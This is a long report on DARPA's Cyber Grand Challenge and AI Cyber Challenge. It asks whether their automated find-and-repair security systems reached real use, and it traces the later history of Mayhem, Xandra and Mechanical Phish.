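# Whether prize competitions produce defensive AI security tools that get deployed

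## What security prizes reward, and what counts as deployment

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to crash it, steal data from it or take over the machine it runs on. DARPA (2016), the US military's research agency, gave Heartbleed as an example of how long such mistakes can last. This flaw in widely used encryption software existed for nearly two and a half years before a fix circulated in spring 2014, and by then it had exposed an estimated half a million secure servers to theft.

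DARPA has twice offered prize money for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Its Cyber Grand Challenge ran from 2014 to 2016, and its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025. Both produced working systems and paid large prizes. It is harder to establish what happened to the systems afterwards, partly because people use "deployed" to mean quite different things.

### Prizes, grants and contracts

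Both contests were inducement prizes, which promise money in advance to whoever best meets a stated goal. The National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020) describes their purpose as stimulating new work, whereas other prizes, such as the Nobel, recognise past achievement.

Governments more often pay for research through grants or procurement contracts than through prizes. With a grant, an agency backs a researcher's proposal and pays while the work goes on. With a procurement contract, it buys specified work from a chosen supplier, usually under detailed instructions. Either way, the agency picks the recipient before seeing the result. With a prize, it announces a problem and pays for the best entries after seeing them. According to *Prize competitions*, a guide from the US General Services Administration, this lets an agency pay only for the best results and attracts people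 from outside the field whom it might never have thought to approach. The Federation of American Scientists reports that a few agencies had run several prize competitions in the early 2000s, and that the federal total had passed 2,000 by the end of fiscal 2022.

The drawback for a security tool is that a prize pays for what judges can measure before the award. A contract can oblige the supplier to install the product, train its users and maintain it for years, but an agency loses most of its influence over prizewinners once it has paid them. That may not matter for a one-off feat such as a record flight, but a tool that repairs software is useful only while somebody keeps running it as the code changes.

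### How a machine finds and repairs a flaw

The contestants in both competitions were cyber reasoning systems: software that finds a flaw, proves it is real and writes a repair, without human help. An invented case shows the steps. Suppose a photo program reads captions from picture files. Each file gives the caption's length as a number, then the caption itself, and the program handles them in two lines:

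```
n = read_number(file);
copy(caption, file, n);     /* caption has room for 64 bytes */
```

The program doesn't check that n is 64 or less. If a file declares a caption of 500 bytes, the program writes 436 bytes past the end of the space it set aside, overwriting whatever was stored there. Often the program crashes, but a skilled attacker may be able to choose those bytes so that the machine runs the attacker's own instructions.

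The system first has to find these two lines among what may be millions. The older method is fuzzing, which means feeding the program large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that passes inputs straight to the part of the software being tested, here the caption reader. Fuzzing suits the caption bug because almost any large number in the right place will trigger it. It works less well when the program only processes inputs that follow an elaborate format. A language model can help by reading the code and working out what sort of file would reach the suspect line. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of AIxCC by competitors and organisers, found that five of the seven finalists used both methods and that most passed results between the two.

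The next step is a proof of vulnerability, an input that makes the program misbehave, which shows that the suspected flaw is real. For the photo program, this could be a file that declares a 500-byte caption and supplies 500 copies of the letter A. Anyone can reproduce the crash by passing that file to the harness.

The crash report points to the line that failed. From there the system works back to the cause and drafts a change, to go between the two original lines:

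```
if (n > 64) return ERROR;
```

The system rebuilds the program with the new line, runs the proof again to check that the crash has gone, and runs the project's own tests to check that ordinary captions still load. If something fails, it uses the error messages to try again. Zhang and colleagues describe some version of this loop in all seven AIxCC finalists.

A patch can pass these checks and still be wrong. A line that rejected captions of exactly 500 bytes would stop the crash from that one file, but over-long captions of other lengths would still crash the program. Discarding every caption would stop all the crashes, but if the project had no test for captions, no check would detect the damage. A semantically correct patch removes the cause of the flaw and leaves the program's intended behaviour unchanged. The code does not always show what behaviour was intended. For example, it may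 not show whether a picture with an over-long caption should fail to open or have its caption cut to 64 bytes. In an open-source project, whose code anyone may read and reuse, that decision falls to a maintainer, who is responsible for accepting changes.

A zero-day is a real flaw that the maintainers do not yet know about. Contest organisers cannot count on a supply of zero-days, so they mostly add their own flaws to the code, which lets them know what there is to find. One of these planted flaws is much like the caption bug. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, describes in *AIxCC curl details* (2025) how the AIxCC organisers added code to curl that copies part of a web server's reply into a fixed-size space.

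### The two DARPA contests

Of the 104 teams that registered for DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in 2014, 28 reached the qualifying event in 2015, where their machines had 24 hours to work through 131 programs. Between them they repaired all 590 flaws that the organisers knew of, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event*. Seven teams went on to the final, with $750,000 each to prepare. There, in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, the machines attacked each other over 96 rounds, which took a little over nine hours by the times in DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Each machine had to protect its own programs, keep them working and look for weaknesses in its opponents'. The programs had no use outside the contest. They were network services written for it, each with at least one memory flaw that an input from the network could trigger, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand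 Challenge Corpus*, and they ran on a special operating system. Chris Eagle, in a 2017 message to the Dailydave mailing list, counted 82 programs in the final and proven flaws in 20 of them. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the first prize of $2 million. Xandra, from a team called TECHx, won $1 million, and Mechanical Phish, from the Santa Barbara team Shellphish, won $750,000.

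AIxCC dropped the head-to-head format and used real open-source code. DARPA ran it with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed credits for models or computing. Trail of Bits (2025), the eventual runner-up, and Zhang and colleagues put the number of competing teams at 42, but CyberScoop reported 90. Seven finalists were chosen at the semifinal in August 2024 and received $2 million each. DARPA scheduled the final to open on 26 June 2025. The finalists' systems ran unattended for about 143 hours on projects written in C and Java, including curl, Wireshark (a network analyser) and PDFBox (a document library). Some tasks covered a whole codebase and others a single proposed change, and repairing a vulnerability earned more points than finding one. DARPA announced the winners in August 2025. Team Atlanta, a group from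 Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, won $3 million, and Theori, a team from the United States and South Korea, won $1.5 million. Together with the semifinal awards and the $7 million that DARPA had set aside for small businesses at the start, these prizes total $29.5 million, the amount advertised in DARPA's *AIxCC*.

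Together the finalists found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. (They also turned up real ones, 18 by DARPA's first count.) Those two totals are not in dispute, but the percentages vary with the number underneath them:

| Measured against | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 70 planted flaws, the figure at the award ceremony | 77% | 61% |
| 63 planted flaws, DARPA's corrected figure | 86% | 68% |
| The 54 planted flaws that the systems found | n/a | 80% |

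The figure of 70 in the first row comes from the ceremony slides of the programme manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Press reports and an episode of DARPA's own podcast also used it. DARPA then revised its written announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), adding an editor's note that a review had put the total at 63, without giving a reason. Carney's slides list 53 challenges drawn from 28 projects, while Zhang and colleagues list 48 challenges from 24 projects, containing 63 planted flaws. Their list leaves out five challenges that came without a harness and earned no points. The seven missing flaws were probably in those five, although neither source gives their location. Either way, 63 is the better denominator because it covers the challenges on which a team could score.

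The revised announcement also contains an error. It gives the share repaired as 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", but 68% is 43 out of 63, and only 54 were found. All these figures combine the results of seven systems, so anyone using just one should expect less. Trail of Bits reported that its second-placed entry found 28 vulnerabilities and successfully patched 19.

Both contests gave some teams money before the final round. Most Cyber Grand Challenge entrants funded themselves, but DARPA (2014) gave seed funding to seven invited teams, and two of those teams took the top two places in 2016. For AIxCC, DARPA (2023) planned to fund up to seven small businesses to compete. Each AIxCC finalist also received $2 million in 2024, which was formally a prize for past performance but paid for another year of development, much as a grant would have. We therefore can't attribute everything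 the contests produced to the incentive of a final prize.

DARPA also hoped for different results from the two competitions. DARPA's *CGC* lists the benefits as expert-level analysis and repair at machine speed, a lasting research community and a public recording of the machines in competition. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets more practical objectives, including adoption of AI-driven analysis tools across open-source projects and at least one application fit for real-world use. The rules partly supported these objectives by requiring teams to agree to release their systems as open-source software before they could accept prizes and enter the final (DARPA, 2024). After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H added a fairly small incentive for actual use, offering $1.4 million, about a twentieth of the original purse, to teams that integrated their technology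 into software relevant to critical infrastructure.

### Five levels of deployment

When AIxCC ended, DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said that by releasing four of the systems that day the agency was "immediately making these tools available for cyber defenders". That was true whether or not any defender downloaded them. A hospital administrator, however, might reasonably call a tool deployed only once it had made the hospital's own computers safer. This report distinguishes such claims by using five levels of deployment, and from here on "deployed" always refers to one of them.

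1. The makers release the code. All seven AIxCC finalists have done so through DARPA's *Open Source Archive*, which also holds the contest's challenges and scoring software.

2. The makers run the system on outside software. The finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, for instance, turned its system on the Linux kernel and related components and found twelve vulnerabilities, according to Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*. Her organisation, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, helped to report the contest's real flaws to maintainers.

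3. Maintainers accept the repairs. Woeste also reports that FuzzingBrain, another finalist's system, found 62 vulnerabilities across 26 projects, of which maintainers confirmed 43 and the projects have patched 36. Her figures do not separate patches that the system wrote from patches that maintainers wrote themselves after reading its report. Strictly, only the system's own patches belong at this level.

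4. People who did not build the system run it routinely. The photo program's maintainers would be an example if they had such a system check every proposed change, month after month and on their own budget, with nobody from the original team on call.

5. The repairs are on working machines. For the photo program, this means that the people who use it have installed the corrected version. The delay can be long even when the repair itself is quick, and the measure of it is patch lag: the time from a flaw's discovery by a defender to the repair's installation on the machines that need it.

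The levels run roughly from easy to hard, but a system need not reach them in order. Levels 1, 2 and 4 concern the tool, while levels 3 and 5 concern the repairs it produces. If the maintainers of a common printing program accept one good patch from FuzzingBrain, ordinary updates can carry it to many computers even if nobody outside the team ever runs FuzzingBrain. A company could also run a system every night and ignore most of the repairs it proposed. Code releases and accepted patches are publicly visible in open-source projects, but routine use and installation mostly happen inside organisations that have no particular reason to publish them. A lack of reports is therefore weaker evidence that nothing happened at levels 4 and 5 than at level 3.

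## Four views of what security prizes achieve

Whether DARPA's contests succeeded depends on which of the five levels is the goal and on what would have happened without the contests. People who ran them, took part in them or studied the results commonly give four answers: prizes deliver working tools, prizes deliver only demonstrations, the real product is people and a research field, or commercial AI overtook the prize. The answers overlap, and members of Team Atlanta, which won AIxCC, have supplied material for all four.

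### Working tools

The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023) states AIxCC's aim as "a new generation of cybersecurity tools". Officials at DARPA, ARPA-H and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which advised the organisers, argue that the contest produced these tools.

Kathleen Fisher, who directs DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said on DARPA's podcast that the competitors began as sceptics, expecting traditional program analysis to win, but found over two years that AI added a great deal. She cited an average of 45 minutes to patch a flaw and about $152 per successful task, called this a "technical miracle", and said that DARPA had taken it "off the table". She seems to have meant that adopters no longer have to take a risk on whether the technology can work at all.

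The low cost surprised Andrew Carney, the programme manager. He said on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that DARPA's technical miracles are usually expensive, and that someone then has to find a cheaper way to do the same thing. In this competition, the teams had kept costs down as they worked. Low cost is important to this view because many of the intended users have little money. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H said on DARPA's podcast that a third of American hospitals are at risk of bankruptcy. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* describes adoption as essential for the sector, and the agency committed $20 million to the prizes and to moving the technology into use.

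Officials also argue that the organisers designed the contest around the eventual users. Carney says the systems received the kinds of bug report and proposed code change that a human developer would review. OpenSSF held monthly meetings where the planners gathered maintainers' feedback, and it credits those meetings with the emphasis on patching. A proof of the flaw and a candidate patch should remove some of the work that a bare report gives a maintainer. Carney adds that teams have since offered maintainers patches nearly identical to the ones the maintainers eventually adopted.

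The free release also lets a hospital supplier use one of these systems without a contract with DARPA or the team that built it. "These tools are yours to use right now," Carney told the audience at the award ceremony. Trail of Bits went further than the rules required and released a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a laptop.

Many organisations could benefit without running the tools. Carney told Cybersecurity Dive in 2026 that the teams' work on open-source packages was already a way to help infrastructure companies, since their suppliers routinely build such packages into equipment. Accepted repairs (level 3) can therefore reach working machines (level 5) without any outside use of the tools (level 4).

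These officials accept that work remains. Carney concedes that the released systems have not yet reached their full potential. In CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*, Roberts says the results are a start towards a point where "maybe we can actually secure networks — maybe". But they think the remaining work is mostly distribution, which is why the bonus money added in 2025 paid up to $10,000 for each project a team helped.

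### Demonstrations

Doubts about usefulness predate AIxCC. Brookings' *Cyber Grand Challenge contrasts today's cybersecurity risks*, a commentary on the 2016 final, congratulated the teams but called the event "the technology demonstration project that it was". It argued that corporate security staff's problems are "seldom technological". A company usually can't alter the commercial software it runs, and often can't even read the code, so if a machine finds a flaw, the company must wait for the vendor to publish a patch. The staff then wait for a change window, a weekly or monthly slot in which the business allows updates. They may also have to leave some servers without updates because nobody knows what will break. The commentary also mentions networks whose owners forbid even a routine scan, and industrial systems running code from the 1990s. The contest in Las Vegas had none of these constraints,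 since each machine could replace its own programs during the game.

The AIxCC organisers removed the obstacle of the closed vendor by choosing open-source code, but they could not remove the incentive to build for the event. Under the rules that Zhang and colleagues describe, a last-minute submission earned half the points of an immediate one, and inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score. FuzzingBrain therefore waited until half the time for a task had passed before submitting patches for flaws it could not prove, and another finalist, Lacrosse, waited until 30 minutes before the deadline. Delaying patches made sense under these rules, but it is of no use to a maintainer.

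The ranking is also a doubtful guide to which system a maintainer should want. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to stability, meaning whether a system kept running. Jeff Diecks, who leads OpenSSF's work on AIxCC, said in another episode of OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that one of the best patch-writing systems lost credit because a late redesign stopped it from submitting all its patches. Team Atlanta wrote that the final demanded "extreme engineering reliability". A deployed tool seems to need that too, but the teams had to achieve it only for one six-day run, in a cloud environment set up for the competition.

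The bluntest judgement comes from people close to the winning entry. In March 2026 Chin, Kim and colleagues, in *OSS-CRS*, reported that all seven released systems "remain largely unusable outside their original teams". They had read the code of all seven and found the same obstacles throughout:

- Every system targeted the contest's own cloud environment, which closed after the final. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines there.
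- Each team had built its own version of the same supporting machinery, such as the software that caps spending on language models.
- Each system was a single block, so that nobody could take the fuzzer from one and the patch writer from another without rebuilding one of them.

The duplicated machinery needs ongoing maintenance. Whenever an AI company changes how outside programs connect to its models, each team has to update its own connection, and a prize for past performance doesn't fund that work. Chin and colleagues were introducing their own shared framework, also called OSS-CRS, so they had some reason to stress the need for it. But OpenSSF, which now hosts the framework, agrees on the main point. In *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, Diecks (2026) writes that many of the systems were difficult to reuse because they depended on the contest's infrastructure.

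Zhang and colleagues contrast contest budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge with the needs of a lone developer, who wants a tool that runs on one machine for almost nothing. Hundreds of dollars can be a lot for a volunteer, even if it is little compared with a consultant's fee.

### People and a research field

One view is that a contest's lasting product is the people it trains, so an abandoned code repository matters little. This view fits the Cyber Grand Challenge especially well, because its machines ran on an operating system that existed only for the contest. DARPA listed a lasting research community among the benefits it expected.

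On this view, a large public prize gives people from separate specialities a reason to work on one problem at the same time, and what they learn outlasts the program they wrote. Tyler Nighswander was on the team that won in 2016 and came third with Theori in 2025. Shellphish reached the final in both years. The contest also changed what some researchers thought worth trying. Fisher expects the AIxCC competitors to approach such tools quite differently from now on, and Carney considers winning over a critic one of the best kinds of victory, because the critic can then become a collaborator.

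Some of the collaboration began only after the contest ended, when OpenSSF set up a special interest group where the former rivals discuss how projects have received their reports. Some projects found it too aggressive when a team's first contact was a patch submitted directly as a proposed change, so the group suggested starting with a report of the flaw and attaching the patch for consideration. Such advice would be hard to find in any of the seven code releases. CRob, who hosts the OpenSSF podcast, said this phase excited him more than the competition and the prize money had.

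The research literature has grown as well. Zhang and colleagues' study has both finalists and organisers as authors, and according to Georgia Tech it was a runner-up for a distinguished paper award at USENIX Security 2026, a leading conference. Other papers, including *Prism* (2026) and *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026), use the contest's flaws as a common test, which lets separate groups compare their methods on the same problems.

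Even sympathisers think the organisers could have got more research out of AIxCC. Zhang and colleagues regret that the organisers collected data mainly for scoring and live monitoring, because the records often don't show why a system failed. They also note that the contest gave teams little reason to explore open-source language models, which would be cheaper for maintainers.

### Overtaken by commercial AI

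The argument that the prize hardly mattered rests largely on findings by people who do not draw that conclusion. According to this argument, the tools of 2025 should be compared with the tools that would have existed in 2025 and 2026 if DARPA had never held the contest, whereas officials compare them with the tools of 2023. AI companies were already improving their models' ability to write and debug code, since programmers pay for that. A model that can follow a large codebase, run the tests and correct its own mistakes has most of what it needs to repair a vulnerability.

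By 2026 such models were finding many serious flaws. Epoch AI notes that severe vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations rose sharply that spring, around the time companies began using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, judged the model as good as elite security researchers. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, although Anthropic called it too dangerous to release publicly, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

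The contest systems may now hold back the models inside them. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the top three AIxCC systems with current models and found that they repaired fewer flaws than the best general-purpose coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read, edit and run code freely. It attributes part of the winning system's shortfall to its age. For example, one component confines every patch to a single function, which helped when models planned badly but hinders a model that plans well. Team Atlanta also tested general agents on crashes from the final, in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). According to *PatchBench*, those tests showed that the agents now patch those flaws well too, and that the choice of model matters more than the framework around it.

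On this view, a contest in a fast-moving field has a timing problem because the organisers must fix the rules and the competitors must settle on a design while the underlying models keep changing. Anything the teams build to compensate for a model's weaknesses loses its value once newer models no longer have those weaknesses.

The contest's defenders have answers. Carney says the organisers kept pushing the teams beyond what current models could do. Responding in Cybersecurity Dive to the excitement over Mythos, Nighswander said "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now". Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits argued there that companies might spend $50,000 or more on searching their code with Claude without realising it, and he expects more of them to consider the cost. Zhang and colleagues regard the two lines of development as complementary because language models still hallucinate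 and give different answers on different runs, so a method of checking them with conventional tools will remain useful as they improve.

### What each view predicts

Few of these people have committed themselves to dated forecasts, but each view implies some.

| View | Two years after a contest | Ten years after | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working tools | Maintainers regularly accept the systems' repairs, and some outsiders run the systems unaided | Automatic repair is an ordinary part of software development, and descendants of the contest systems do some of it | The released code sits unused, or accepted repairs dwindle once the bonus money stops |
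| Demonstrations | Only the makers can run the systems, and they have rewritten much of the code | The original systems are idle, and people remember the contest mainly as a proof that the feat was possible | Outsiders run a system month after month, at their own expense and with little rewriting |
| People and a field | Joint papers, shared tests, and newcomers from outside the finalist teams | Former contestants lead research groups, companies and later contests | Contestants leave the subject, or turn out to have been doing the same work before the prize |
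| Overtaken | General coding agents match the contest systems, and maintainers prefer them | The tools in use owe nothing traceable to the contest | Commercial developers adopt the contest's methods, or contest designs keep an advantage when both sides use the same model |

The Cyber Grand Challenge final reached its tenth anniversary in August 2026, so the ten-year forecasts can already be tested against one real case. The AIxCC final will not be two years old until August 2027. Cybersecurity Dive compares AIxCC to DARPA's first contest for self-driving cars, in 2004, which took years to lead to anything on the market. Someone who accepts that comparison could reasonably refuse to count slow uptake in 2026 as a failure.

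Some of the likeliest evidence will not show which view is right. If FuzzingBrain's own team runs the tool and a maintainer accepts the patch, an official can count a working tool, while a sceptic can point out that the makers still had to operate it. Such cases are even harder to interpret because DARPA paid for this sort of activity until its bonus scheme closed in March 2026. The teams' work without that money is more informative. According to OpenSSF's *AIxCC Part 3*, Trail of Bits has committed prize winnings to maintaining Buttercup, which is a counterexample to the claim that nobody pays for upkeep, at least while the winnings last.

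The forecast about people is the easiest to satisfy, because any contest that attracts dozens of teams will lead to some careers and papers, and security researchers tend to stay in security. A stricter test is whether contestants went on to do more work in automated repair than similar researchers who never entered.

### Where the four views part

The most direct disagreement is about whether the systems were used after the contests, and it is partly about what should count as use. Carney can point to repairs in an open-source package that reach the software built on it, and by that standard it hardly matters who ran the tool. Chin and colleagues want a system that an outsider can install and run on a new project. Both could be right about the same tool. Settling what happened requires knowing who ran each system after its contest, for how long, and who paid for it.

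The realism of the tasks also matters. If Carney is right that they closely resembled a developer's work, a high score is good evidence that a system would help a maintainer. The evidence is much weaker if the planted flaws, ready-made harnesses and scoring rules made the work easier or different. Even a realistic contest could fail to produce a usable tool, for the reasons of cost and upkeep that Chin and colleagues give.

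Much of the officials' case also depends on the quality of the repairs. A cost of $152 per task is impressive if the patch is right. Diecks reports that a manual review of 630 AI-written patches found between 20% and 40% of them semantically incorrect, although all the incorrect ones had passed the automatic checks. If a skilled person has to read every patch, that person's time belongs in the price. General coding agents make the same kind of mistake, so anyone who thinks they have replaced the contest systems has to show that their repairs are sound as well. (Whether cheap repair helps defenders more than attackers is a further dispute, on which people who agree about prizes can differ.)

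The hardest disagreement to settle is over what would have happened without the prize. Someone could accept that the tools work, the tasks were realistic and the patches are good, and still think that AI companies would have supplied the equivalent within a year. The best evidence against this view would be a record of the contest influencing those companies. Carney describes a possible example from the 2024 semifinal, when a team's system found a real flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. He says that two Google research groups, Project Zero and DeepMind, later wrote that the discovery had inspired them.

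## What earlier government contests left in use

Two of the seven Cyber Grand Challenge finalists became commercial products that parts of the US military have used, and a third improved a toolkit that other laboratories and companies adopted. For the most part, users wanted the software that finds flaws and did not use the software that repairs them.

None of the 2016 machines relied on machine learning. They followed reasoning procedures that their programmers had prescribed, as Cary (2021) points out in *Robot Hacking Games*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Their history is therefore weak evidence of how well a language model repairs code, but better evidence on buyers, licences and upkeep, which cause trouble for any repair system.

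### Mayhem: from self-repair to testing

David Brumley and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built Mayhem as a research tool before it competed in the Cyber Grand Challenge. Computer Weekly's *Bugcrowd brings Mayhem AI to bear on ethical hacking community* dates their company, ForAllSecure, to 2012, two years before teams registered for the contest. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes a study in which the researchers ran Mayhem on all 37,391 programs then available for the Debian version of Linux, for about five minutes each, and found 13,875 new bugs at 28 cents per bug. The prize therefore doesn't account for the tool's existence or its ability to find flaws.

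The contest required Mayhem to repair programs and to decide when a repair was worth making. Mayhem first generated tests that recorded a program's normal behaviour. It then added general protections, which make attacks harder even when no flaw is known, and wrote a specific check wherever it had found a flaw. It reran the tests on each patched version and measured how much the patch slowed the program. If the slowdown exceeded 5%, Mayhem might keep running the flawed original unless it predicted an attack.

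This caution suited the scoring. *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017), a talk by one of Xandra's builders, breaks the final scores into three parts. Mayhem ranked sixth of seven both at defending its programs and at attacking its rivals', but first at keeping its programs working and fast. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), by the rival team of the same name, adds that Mayhem broke down in the middle of the final and kept its lead by doing nothing.

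The Pentagon became a customer about a year later. Its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings start-ups' technology into the armed forces, had begun a programme named Voltron to find and fix flaws in military software. CyberScoop's *The tech behind the DARPA Grand Challenge winner will now be used* reported in 2017 that ForAllSecure had won a seven-figure, two-year Voltron contract covering systems that included Navy ships and aircraft. Brumley said the Defense Department was largely interested in Mayhem's "self-healing" abilities, and the contract's listed uses included custom patching. He also thought the 2016 final was the first time the department had really seen autonomy in cybersecurity, which would mean that the contest helped ForAllSecure mainly by showing Mayhem to a customer.

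Several start-ups worked on Voltron. By DIU's account, their tools could detect unknown flaws in aircraft software within minutes, Inside Defense reports.

Mayhem's pace of adoption is a useful comparison for AIxCC, which in December 2026 is sixteen months past its final. At the same point after its own contest, Mayhem had some private technology firms as customers and one military trial.

DIU awarded a much larger contract on 23 April 2020. It ran for five years and opened Mayhem to any part of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. Eversden, a reporter for the defence news site C4ISRNET, named four users:

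- the Air Force's 96th Cyberspace Test Group
- the Air Force's 90th Cyberspace Operations Squadron
- the Naval Sea Systems Command
- the Army's C5ISR Center, which works on communications, computing and surveillance.

All four buyers had worked with ForAllSecure throughout more than three years of prototypes, so they already knew the product's faults. The contract is therefore better evidence of the product's usefulness than a first sale would be.

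The contract may have been worth less than the reported $45 million. Wired's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon* (2020) called it a $45 million contract, as did most of the coverage. ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense* describes $45 million as a ceiling, the most that military buyers could order, and the company's 2020 press release says "up to $45 million". Neither the company's announcements nor the press coverage gives a total for the orders that followed. If the full amount had been spent evenly over the five years, it would have come to $9 million a year. That seems too much for a company that had 11 people about six months after the five years ended, although it may have shrunk by then.

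#### Why the repairs went

By 2020 ForAllSecure was selling a testing product. *ForAllSecure*, an entry in DIU's catalogue, still has "Remediation" in its title, but the description covers only finding flaws and generating tests.

ForAllSecure focused on finding vulnerabilities partly because its "design partners", early users who tried each version and suggested changes, steered it that way. The company also reckoned that finding, patching and strategy would each take years to turn from research into a product, so it had to choose. Even the part it chose needed a great deal of work. ForAllSecure itself called an early version, 0.4, "terrible in more than one dimension". Military users wanted to run Mayhem on their own premises, often on highly secured networks, while companies wanted it in a commercial cloud, and supporting both took perhaps 20% longer. Users also needed tutorials. Brumley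 told Eversden that a contest system "really only has to work for the developers", whereas a product has to be installed at many unfamiliar sites.

The other reason was legal. Lawyers warned that if Mayhem rewrote a licensed program, even reliably, the customer might break the licence or lose the right to the vendor's support. ForAllSecure said in 2020 that it thought it could solve this problem and that early customers would see the result first.

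ForAllSecure did keep one part of the repair system. Mayhem had tested its own patches before using them in the contest, and the company built the same kind of check into the product so developers could see whether a change had broken something that used to work.

The best public example of routine use comes from outside the military. In late 2019 David Haynes, a security engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, tried Mayhem on software that resizes images for websites. He gave it several sample photos, and Mayhem altered them until one triggered an unnoticed bug and crashed the program. Wired reported that Cloudflare then made Mayhem one of its standard security tools. That counts as level 4, but Cloudflare used Mayhem to find flaws, and its own programmers presumably fixed them.

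#### The sale to Bugcrowd

ForAllSecure later renamed itself Mayhem Security. On 4 November 2025 Bugcrowd, which organises freelance hackers to look for flaws in its customers' systems, announced that it had bought the company (SiliconANGLE, *Bugcrowd acquires AI security startup Mayhem to fuse hacker ingenuity*, 2025). CyberScoop's *Bugcrowd acquires Mayhem Security to advance AI-powered security testing* reported that all 11 employees had moved to Bugcrowd, and CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing* cited Bugcrowd for the same number. Mayhem had raised at least $36 million from investors, including $21 million in 2022.

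The two companies did not disclose the price. Bugcrowd told Kovacs, in *Bugcrowd Acquires Application Security Firm Mayhem*, that the purchase had nearly doubled Bugcrowd's valuation, which reports had put at more than $1 billion in 2024. That would be a remarkable increase from acquiring 11 people and their software, and outsiders cannot check the claim without the price.

When it was sold, Mayhem offered automated testing of code and of the interfaces through which programs exchange data. According to Computer Weekly, it also had a newer line of business, simulated environments in which AI developers train their models to run, break and test software. A descendant of the 2016 winner may therefore have helped train the general-purpose models that now compete with contest systems, although no customer for these environments is named in the reports of the sale.

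In September 2025, five weeks before the announcement, the Missile Defense Agency also gave ForAllSecure a two-year research contract, separate from the DIU agreement. The contract is worth up to $1,974,601, almost exactly the value of the first prize in 2016, and HigherGov's *HQ086025CE022* (2025) lists it as needing about five full-time staff.

### The other six finalists

Xandra, the runner-up, has the best claim to have kept automatic repair going. GrammaTech, a company with a long history of government-funded research, built it with the University of Virginia. According to *Xandra* (Nguyen-Tuong, Davidson and Hiser, 2018), the system came first at preventing exploits. Davidson says a rival got past its defences only once, on one program in one round.

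GrammaTech developed Xandra into a product called Proteus. Writing for the company, Flores Montoya says in *Our Contender for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that Proteus "owes its existence" to the 2016 contest, a stronger claim than anyone could make for Mayhem. Proteus finds and repairs flaws directly in compiled programs, so its users don't need the source code. GrammaTech's *Cybersecurity Automation for DevSecOps Pipelines* reports that a major Defense Department customer received Proteus in 2021 and applied it to a complex mission-planning system, where it automatically found and repaired vulnerabilities.

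If that customer later used the repaired programs in its work, this would be a rare case of level 5. GrammaTech does not say whether it did or who the customer is. The company has also announced that Proteus is ["Awardable"], a Pentagon marketplace term meaning that military buyers may order the product. The status does not show that any have bought it.

In announcing the listing, GrammaTech quoted its chief executive on the product's "potential" to help the department, which suggests the company was still looking for buyers.

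Contracts appear to have paid for much of Proteus's development. GrammaTech acknowledges six contracts, from the Air Force, the Army, the Navy, DARPA and others, while its prize for second place was $1 million. The company based its AIxCC entry on Proteus. The entry won one of the $1 million small-business awards but did not reach the final.

Mechanical Phish was built by Shellphish, a team made up mostly of students and researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara. About a dozen of them put it together in just over three months. They published the code, which is level 1, but angr, a toolkit for analysing compiled programs, proved more useful. Their laboratory had started angr before the contest, and it made up about 70,000 of the system's 100,000 lines. Academic software often works just well enough to produce a paper, but Mechanical Phish had to run for ten hours without human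 intervention. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues credit the contest with an "extreme improvement" in angr's reliability and speed, and say that laboratories and companies around the world have since used it in their own projects.

The patching component fared worse, and the team concluded that its method was not a good choice for large, real software. The component translated a compiled program back into an editable form, inserted the changes and reassembled the result. It had to distinguish instructions and addresses from ordinary data, which was fairly easy in the small contest programs, but a wrong guess could break the program.

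Shoshitaishvili and colleagues also worked out how other strategies would have scored. A team lost defence points for one round when it installed a patch, and Mechanical Phish patched readily. It would have won if it had patched only the programs it could attack. The contest was meant to advance automatic repair, but Mechanical Phish would still have come third, with slightly more points than it did get, if it had neither patched nor attacked.

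The team later researched cooperation between people and machines. At the DEF CON hacking contest that followed the final, Mechanical Phish monitored how its human teammates used each program and took their inputs as starting points. More than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from this method. Ruoyu Wang, who helped build Mechanical Phish, later worked on bug-finding software that requests human help, according to ASU Fulton Schools' *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon*.

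The other four finalists have left much less of a public trail.

| 2016 finalist | Builders | What followed | Highest level with public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | A testing product, sold to Bugcrowd in 2025 | 4, for finding flaws |
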